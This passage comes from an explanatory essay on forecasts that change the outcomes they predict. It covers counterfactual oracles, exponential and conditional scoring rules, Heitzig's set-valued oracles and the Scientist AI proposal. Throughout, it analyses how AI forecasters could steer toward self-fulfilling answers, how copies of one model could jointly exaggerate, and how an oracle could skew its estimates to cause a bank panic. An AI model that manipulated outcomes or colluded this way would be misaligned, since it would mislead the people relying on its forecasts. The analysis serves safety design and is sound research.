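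In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig objects that such an answer describes a world where nobody has read it, which is the wrong world for anyone who has. This matters to a depositor who wants to know what other depositors will do after reading the newspaper, but it matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that they can then prevent from coming true.

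The design also needs many questions, because the oracle learns only from erased forecasts. With a 1 per cent chance of erasure, collecting 1,000 scored outcomes takes about 100,000 questions. People also have to go without the erased forecasts, even when they badly need them. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone still has to test the treatment after an erasure, or there is no outcome to score. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the system's planning model. This avoids real erasures, but the answers are only as good as the system's model of a world where nobody reads the forecasts.

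### When the other forecasts stay public

Suppose ten companies each run a counterfactual oracle, each with its own 1 per cent draw, and the newspaper publishes the average of the forecasts that remain. When one company's draw erases its forecast, depositors usually still see the average of the other nine. If those nine forecasts are all 0.9, the chance of a run is 0.9, and the tenth oracle does best by forecasting 0.9 too. The group can settle on any of the bank's three fixed points, much as it could under ordinary scoring. The draws would erase all ten forecasts only once in 10²⁰ questions, so the oracles would never learn what happens when depositors read nothing.

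Joint exaggeration can also return. In the milder example, where f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p, two oracles that decide independently both report 0.6. If both instead report 0.8 and a random draw erases one forecast, the other still raises the true probability to 0.68. The erased forecast then scores 0.536, compared with 0.52 when both report 0.6. Copies of one model that treat their reports as linked would therefore still exaggerate, even if each maximized only its score in the current episode.

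Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed a related problem. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* also lists interactions between oracles among the factors that determine how safe the design is.

A single draw that erases all the forecasts at once would fix both problems. The oracles would then earn rewards only when depositors had read none of their forecasts, so neither independent oracles nor linked copies could gain by reporting anything but 0.3. Sharing the draw requires no more questions than running one oracle. But it would work only if rival companies agreed to it and depositors had no other forecast to consult, such as a prediction market price.

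### A scoring rule for forecasts that move the outcome

Oesterheld and colleagues let people read every forecast and change the payment instead. For yes-or-no questions they use an exponential rule. Apart from a constant factor, its expected value is

S(p, q) = e^(Kp) × (q − p + 1/K)

where p is the report, q is the true probability and K is a number that the designer chooses. The earlier limit on errors depended on the slope and curvature of the score for honest reports, and under this rule the curvature is K times the slope everywhere. The error in the best report, when that report is short of certainty, is therefore the slope of the response function divided by K, and a large enough K makes it as small as the designer likes.

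The table applies the rule to the milder example. The last column compares the penalty for the same small misreport at two true probabilities.

| Scoring rule | Best report | True probability | Penalty at 0.9 relative to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.80 | 0.68 | The same |
| Exponential, K = 10 | 0.667 | 0.627 | 3,000 times as large |
| Exponential, K = 20 | 0.633 | 0.613 | 9 million times as large |
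| Exponential, K = 40 | 0.617 | 0.607 | 79 trillion times as large |

When K is 40, the error falls from 12 percentage points to 1, but the forecaster has almost no reason to be careful about unlikely events. A model trained this way might forecast much worse near one half than near two thirds. Paying a person this way could mean offering millions of dollars for accuracy in one part of the range and a few cents in another.

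Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this drawback. If the response function may have a slope of up to 1 and the designer wants errors below one percentage point, their formula implies that the penalty for a small misreport must be at least 560 times as large at some probabilities as at others. For errors below half a point, the ratio must be at least 14 million.

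With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When there are only two, a forecaster can only move its report up or down, and the rule can penalise both moves heavily. With a third outcome, it can also move its report sideways, between forecasts that would earn the same score if they were honest. This lowers its score only slightly, and if readers respond by making the outcome more predictable, the forecaster gains overall. When the forecaster's influence is weak, the smallest possible error grows at least in proportion to that influence. But the proof gives a lower bound of only about 1.3 per cent of the response function's slope, so it doesn't rule out rules that work fairly well.

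Reshaping the score also doesn't stop the forecaster from choosing between fixed points. The exponential rule gives higher scores to higher probabilities, so the forecaster prefers the highest fixed point. In the bank example with K at 40, the best report is about 0.93, which makes a run about 92 per cent likely. A designer could reverse the rule to favour the lowest fixed point, which would suit a bank, where nearly everyone wants calm. But the forecaster's score would then depend enormously on the outcome, and if it had other ways of influencing events, it might use them.

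This rule holds up well against groups that exaggerate. When several forecasters act independently, each makes an error equal to its influence weight times the slope, divided by K. Even if they all exaggerate together, the error is no larger than a lone forecaster's, which is 1 point in the last row of the table. But they would share a very strong preference for the same fixed point, which would give them more reason to settle on it together.

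### Asking what happens after each response

As in the earlier example, a health agency that vaccinates only when it expects an outbreak can make every forecast wrong. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) avoid this as Hudson does, by asking for a separate forecast for each response the agency could make. The forecaster can then say that an outbreak is certain without vaccination and impossible with it, and be correct whatever the agency does.

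This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. Boeken and colleagues call the conditional probability "forecast-invariant" when publishing a different forecast wouldn't change it. They prove that, when we know only which things can cause which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the response blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome.

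An agency's decision may satisfy this condition, but the behaviour of a crowd often won't. Suppose the newspaper forecasts the chance of a run on a bank if the central bank offers it a loan. Depositors still read the forecast, which may frighten them whether or not the loan comes. The newspaper could instead forecast whether the bank will fail if a fifth of its deposits leave within a week. Readers would then learn something about the bank's cash and assets, but not whether other depositors are about to withdraw their money.

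Even when forecast-invariance holds, a forecaster scored by an ordinary rule can still gain by lying about one response, as in the two-product example. Boeken and colleagues prove that essentially no ordinary scoring rule can ensure correct forecasts for every way readers might choose their response, even if every response always has some chance of happening. They propose two workarounds.

The first rule is for readers who always take the action that looks best. The forecaster receives the reader's own payoff plus a small reward for accuracy. The accuracy reward must be too small to make up for a worse action, so the reader has to know a minimum difference in expected payoff between any two actions. In the earlier hospital example, a patient has an 80 per cent chance of surviving with extra care and 10 per cent without it. Suppose the forecaster earns 1 if the patient survives, plus half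 of one minus the Brier score. Honesty earns 1.22 on average, while a lie that leads the hospital to withhold care earns 0.56. If only accuracy were rewarded, the lie would earn more. The drawback is that this rule gives the forecaster a direct stake in what happens. If the hospital uses several forecasters, it also has to reward each of them for the same survivors.

The other payment depends only on the forecaster's error. It keeps the quadratic score's penalty for error and drops the reward for lopsided odds. The sponsor can't observe the true probability, but can estimate the penalty if the same forecast and response apply to several similar events:

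penalty = (r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

Here p is the forecast, n is the number of events and r is the share that happened. The second term corrects for chance. Suppose the newspaper publishes 0.8 for each of two banks and the true probability is 0.68. The penalty is 0.04 if both have runs, −0.16 if one does and 0.64 if neither does. The penalty averages 0.0144, which is the squared error. The estimate is very noisy with so few banks, but the noise doesn't change which forecast is best on average. The method can't handle a single election, because it needs at least two outcomes for each response.

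This payment doesn't require forecast-invariance, and it deals with joint exaggeration better than anything else in this section. In the milder example, two forecasters who both report 0.8 each have an average penalty of 0.0144, while two who both report 0.6 have none. Copies that change their reports together also gain nothing by exaggerating. The penalty is zero at all three of the bank's fixed points, so the forecasters have no reason to prefer a predictable outcome to an uncertain one.

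The payment may also remove the reward for learning. All five forecasters in the table of 1,000 banks near the start had perfect reliability, so if the sponsor groups banks only by the forecast they received, all five would have an average penalty of zero. The forecaster that worked out which banks were weak would earn no more than one that published 0.6 for every bank. To reward its knowledge, the sponsor would have to sort the banks into similar groups without using the forecasts, which requires some of the knowledge it was trying to buy.

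Conditional forecasts also help models that retrain on their own results. Boeken and colleagues show that a single round of retraining can produce a correct forecast if forecast-invariance holds, every response always has some chance of happening, and there is enough data and a model flexible enough to represent the correct forecast. In the vaccination example, the model would need data on outcomes from years with and without vaccination. When several forecasters publish, the response must also block the influence of all their forecasts.

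### Fixing the choice in advance

Heitzig's proposal accepts that forecasts influence events and tries to remove the oracle's choice between self-fulfilling answers. The oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of one number, and a rule written beforehand determines the set. For an interval, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with the baseline, which is the probability of the event if the oracle says nothing.
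2. Work out the probability if the oracle published that number, and stretch the interval to include it.
3. Do the same with the new number, and continue until the interval stops growing.

This method requires a continuous response function that never slopes downwards. The reaction to a published range must also lie between the lowest and highest reactions that the individual numbers in it would cause. The result is an interval from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated publication would lead to.

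The general theory relies on a map that takes a set of probabilities and returns every probability that could result if readers acted on the whole set or any part of it. The map is order-preserving, meaning that enlarging the input set never removes a probability from the output. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that such a map has a least fixed point, which is the smallest set that the map returns unchanged. However readers narrow that set down, the resulting probability will still be inside it.

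For the bank, the answer depends on the baseline:

| Chance of a run with no forecast | Reported interval |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 0.59 | 0.10 to 0.59 |
| 0.61 | 0.61 to 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.90 |

From a baseline of 0.3, the successive numbers are 0.3, 0.246, 0.195 and so on down to 0.1. Readers learn that the bank is probably safe, and the true probability after publication will be between 0.10 and about 0.25. They learn more if the oracle also says which end is the baseline, because the baseline is the probability without the forecast and the other end is where the public's reaction leads.

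The answer is much less useful near the tipping point. An interval from 0.10 to 0.59 rules out little, and a two-point change in the baseline changes it to 0.61 to 0.90. Heitzig also describes an "even-handed" version that must include every self-fulfilling number. For all four baselines in the table, it gives 0.10 to 0.90. This interval treats calm and panic alike, and readers can correctly learn from it that the outcome depends on them, but they learn very little about the bank.

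Limiting answers to intervals is also a choice. In one of Heitzig's examples, investors and the founder of a startup react to a forecast of its success, and a wide range of probabilities unsettles the founder. Without the limit, the answer contains every probability from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40. Heitzig regards the choice between the smallest set and the even-handed one as open, but people make it before anyone asks a question, so the oracle can't use it to steer.

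The oracle can still affect the answer through its estimates. For example, it could cause a panic by putting the baseline at 0.61 instead of 0.59. Heitzig proposes having one network predict the reaction to each possible report and a separate program search for the least fixed point. Training would reward the network only for accuracy, regardless of which answer the search chose. But outcomes show only the reaction to the report the oracle actually published, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the others. Erasing some forecasts at random would reveal the baseline, with the same drawback as for a counterfactual oracle.

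Heitzig designed the rule to fit into a larger proposal called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that learns from a fixed dataset, with no reward that depends on what its published forecasts cause. Separate code withholds any answer that the predictor rates as too likely to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. One assumption is that such predictors are rare, because they would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Their design also forbids developers from selecting new predictors based on how earlier ones performed in use. One developer can follow that rule, but customers would still be selecting between predictors if they switched to whichever company's forecasts came true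 most often.

When several oracles follow Heitzig's rule separately, they have the same leak as counterfactual oracles. Suppose a thousand forecasters share the influence over depositors, and all but one report 0.9. The chance of a run is then 0.9 even if the remaining forecaster reports nothing. That forecaster's baseline is therefore 0.9, its own forecast has almost no effect, and the rule gives the single number 0.9. Every forecaster could follow the rule exactly and still help sustain the panic.

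Measuring the baseline with all the forecasters silent solves that problem, but the forecasters could still estimate it differently. If half of them put it at 0.58 and the rest at 0.62, the first group reports a range of 0.10 to 0.58 and the second reports 0.62 to 0.90. Averaging the ends gives 0.36 to 0.74, which breaks Heitzig's rule because readers who settled on 0.36 would lower the chance of a run to about 0.31, below that range. The forecasters would have to agree on one baseline first and then do a single search.
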